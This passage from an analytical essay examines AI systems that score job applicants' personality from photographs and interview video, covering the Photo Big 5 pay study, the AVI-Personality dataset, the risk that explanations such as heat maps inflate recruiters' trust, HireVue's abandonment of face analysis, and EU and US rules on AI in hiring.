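The strongest argument for such scores may be that they predict something employers care about. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran an updated version of Kachur and colleagues' algorithm on LinkedIn photographs of about 97,000 people with MBAs from US business schools, and called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5".

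They combined the five scores into an index of "desirable" personality, using whichever weights best predicted the outcome, and compared the top fifth of people with the bottom fifth:

| Difference in pay in the first job after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Controlling for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also controlling for type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |
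| For comparison: gap between white and Black graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |

These differences are too large to dismiss as noise in a sample of this size. But the pay figures Guenzel and colleagues used are estimates, which the data company Revelio Labs based on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The photographs therefore predict which jobs people hold, and two people with the same title at the same firm may differ in ways the estimate misses. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

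More importantly, the result doesn't show that the scores measure personality. Interviewers also see faces, and if they prefer a certain kind of face for no good reason, people with that face will get better jobs and any score that reflects that kind of face will predict pay. Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness and race, but software estimated attractiveness and some of the race data, and controlling for a rough measure of something removes only part of its influence.

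They also compared the LinkedIn pictures with photographs from business-school directories, taken eight years earlier on average, and got very similar scores. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect successful people paying for better portraits. It also shows that the score is stable, but that doesn't establish that it measures personality, because facial features such as the shape of the nose are stable too.

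In the 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earn more in occupations whose demands match their photo-based traits. We would expect this pattern if the scores contained some information about personality, but also if employers in different occupations favoured different kinds of face.

### Trained observers and a proper interview

All these studies start from little evidence, either a photograph or fifteen seconds of video. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful attempt. Its 646 participants applied for a fictitious management traineeship by recording answers to six questions. The interview system that combined action units with transcripts used these recordings. Four of the questions targeted one trait each. For example, a question about how participants usually behave in a new team was meant to bring out extraversion.

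At least three psychologists with nine hours of training rated each person. Their average ratings correlated with the participants' own questionnaires at 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.42 means only 64 per cent of pairs are in the right order. Self-reports are also imperfect measures of personality, especially when a job is at stake. But a model trained to copy these raters can't be expected to predict applicants' personalities much more accurately than the raters did.

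Zhang and colleagues also tested about 30 models against the psychologists' ratings. They don't list the error of a constant guess, but two of the video models, ViT-MAE and SigLIP2, have identical errors to three decimals on all four traits, averaging 0.214. Both had probably learned to give everyone the average. Compared with that figure:

- The best model that used only video had an average squared error of 0.161, about 25 per cent lower.
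- The best model that used only the words had 0.125, about 42 per cent lower.
- The best combination of words, sound and video had 0.123.

So the face added almost nothing to the words. VAT was the best network on First Impressions in the benchmark by Liao and colleagues, but its error here was 0.310, worse than what was probably a constant guess. The small training set of 452 people may partly explain this. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that a network that does well on YouTube clips will also do well on interviews.

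This dataset includes self-reports, so observers' ratings can be checked for bias, which isn't possible with First Impressions. Gender accounted for 17.7 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in observers' ratings of emotionality and 13.2 per cent in the self-reports, so the gender difference in the ratings isn't necessarily stereotyping. For conscientiousness, the figures were 1.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so observers saw a gender difference that the participants themselves hardly reported.

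The psychologists' personality ratings explained 18 to 27 per cent of the variation in recruiters' judgements of the same people, while self-reports explained 3 to 11 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the ratings. But the psychologists and recruiters watched the same recordings, so a charming speaker could have impressed both. The study also could not show who would have done the job well, because nobody in it did the job.

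### The case for these models

Escalante and colleagues would rather have a machine that can "explain why the biased human assessor denied the job interview" than one that denies someone an interview because of their face. Explaining the assessor's decision is the most convincing use, because the assessor's impression is what one wants to know. If a company trains a model on its recruiters' past decisions and finds that a darker picture lowers the score, it has learned something about its recruiters. The explanation must be faithful to the model and the model must match the recruiters, but here the score needn't be true of the applicants.

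To learn how its own recruiters judge applicants, the company would have to use their decisions, because a model of 2,500 crowd workers' judgments from 2016 can't be used to find out what one manager in Leeds thinks of headscarves.

Coaching works on the same principle. An applicant can benefit from knowing that interviewers respond well to a brighter room or a livelier voice, even if neither reflects ability. Coaching is less attractive when interviewers favor people who look younger or whiter, because honest advice would then be to look that way.

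Kachur and colleagues accept that photographs can hardly replace normal personality tests, but they see a use for prediction from photographs where speed matters more than accuracy. If an employer keeps the top half of applicants by a score that correlates 0.24 with a trait, the group's average on that trait rises by 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.19 standard deviations. Over 10,000 applicants that is a real gain, and photographs are almost free. Guenzel and colleagues add that applicants can fake a questionnaire, and that the photo scores are nearly unrelated to grades and test results, so they may add information.

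The employer benefits, though, while individuals are harmed by the errors. With a questionnaire, applicants at least answer questions about themselves. Guenzel and colleagues insist that they are not advocating the use of these scores in hiring. They point out that a fairness correction can equalise results between racial groups, but it doesn't settle whether an employer may reject one white man rather than another because of his face. Someone who works hard at becoming more organised may also get the same score as before, because their face hasn't changed.

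### The case against

Critics see this as physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character. Gizmodo covered the Photo Big 5 study as a return of phrenology, which read character from the shape of the skull. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* notes that critics have listed the algorithm's original paper among about two dozen examples of "ML-laundered" junk science. In their view, machine learning makes a discredited idea look like a neutral discovery in the data.

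The charge is strong against claims about bone structure. Kosinski's results largely undercut the best-known one, and Kachur and colleagues can't show that their network used fixed features. The charge is weaker against the modest claim that photographs people choose of themselves contain some information about them, because a correlation of 0.24 on people the network hadn't seen is hard to explain otherwise. But a little information isn't a good reason to judge someone by a photograph. According to the survey *First Impressions* (2018), Olivola and Todorov found that judges were generally less accurate than if they had ignored appearance, because they gave it too much weight.

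Jacques Junior and colleagues, who work in the field, reach a similar conclusion. They don't think anyone should use such systems yet in legal matters, job interviews or other decisions that affect people's prospects.

### When an explanation makes a bad score convincing

A recruiter may dismiss a conscientiousness score of 0.35 shown alone, but the same score looks like the result of an examination when it comes with a heat map and a paragraph about averted eyes. Experiments on other tasks suggest a real danger that people will trust a score too much because it comes with an explanation.

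In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right. Their answers were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

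People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model, and showed some of them the model's weights. Seeing the weights helped people predict what a model with only two inputs would do, but made them worse at noticing when a model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

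In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed networks, explanations made people somewhat more cautious, so the effect varies. But a dog's breed and an apartment's price can be checked, while a recruiter never finds out how conscientious a rejected applicant was. That makes it much harder to learn when to distrust the score.

Researchers could test this by showing recruiters real interview videos with scores shuffled between applicants. Half of the recruiters would also see convincing heat maps. If those recruiters followed the shuffled scores more closely than the others did, the maps would be doing harm.

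### What HireVue gave up

HireVue, a US company that runs recorded job interviews for large employers, used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their words. Guenzel and colleagues quote in their slides the company's earlier claim that these assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence, communication skills and personality traits. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue.

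HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said language analysis had improved so much that the pictures now added little. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of words and video supports this.

Complaints continued after HireVue stopped analyzing faces. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed one in Colorado on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who did not get a promotion at the software company Intuit after a HireVue interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech analysis works worse for deaf people and for speakers of some dialects. Intuit and HireVue rejected the allegations.

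Other vendors have continued to offer personality profiles from video. Retorio was one of them at the time of the tests with glasses and bookshelves. Guenzel and colleagues describe the algorithms in this market as largely proprietary and opaque, so outsiders usually can't tell how much a profile depends on the face.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines from that month extend it to job applicants.

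Personality isn't an emotion, and the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data such as a face. A network that predicts conscientiousness directly from pixels may therefore fall outside the ban, but the ban probably covers a system that first classifies the applicant as happy or angry, as the later version of Wicaksana's model does.

Describing action units comes close to what the Act's rules on inferring emotion cover. The Act's introductory text exempts the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An explanation that says "The lip corners rose in 40 per cent of the frames" should therefore be acceptable, but one that says "The applicant showed genuine happiness" infers an emotion. A language model that turns action units into friendly prose could easily write the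 second sentence.

The Act also classes AI that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Scoring someone's personality is profiling. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine the training data for bias, state how accurate the systems are, and design them so that a human can overrule them. The Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

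Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a rejected applicant the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them seriously enough. This and the other high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, for recruitment systems until December 2027 at the latest.

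Data protection law already provides a related right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to produce a person's credit score, in a form that person could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

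### What US law requires

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in hiring, but general discrimination law applies. If a selection method puts a protected group at a clear disadvantage, the employer must show that the method is job-related. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, explicitly cover software that analyses facial expressions in online interviews.

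Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants before a video interview that AI will assess them, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get their consent. Since 2026, it has also banned employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires a yearly bias audit that compares selection rates or scores by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. This audit could catch the gap for African-American women, but it doesn't test whether the score measures anything.

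| Requirement | Heat map | List of action units |
|---|---|---|
| EU: role of the AI and main elements of the decision | No, it doesn't show how the score led to the rejection | Partly, if the list is faithful and the employer adds how the score counted |
| EU court: procedure and principles actually applied | No | Partly, if it states how each movement changed the score |
| Illinois: how the AI works and what it uses | Not needed | Useful as a general description |
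| New York City: bias audit | No | No |
| US discrimination law: related to the job | No | No |

The court's suggestion fits the edits described earlier better than it fits either column. An employer could tell the applicant with the dark room that it rejected everyone with a conscientiousness score below 0.40, that she scored 0.35, and that she would have scored 0.41 with a brighter lamp. She could check this by recording the video again, and she would have a good reason to challenge the decision, because her lighting has nothing to do with how organised she is.
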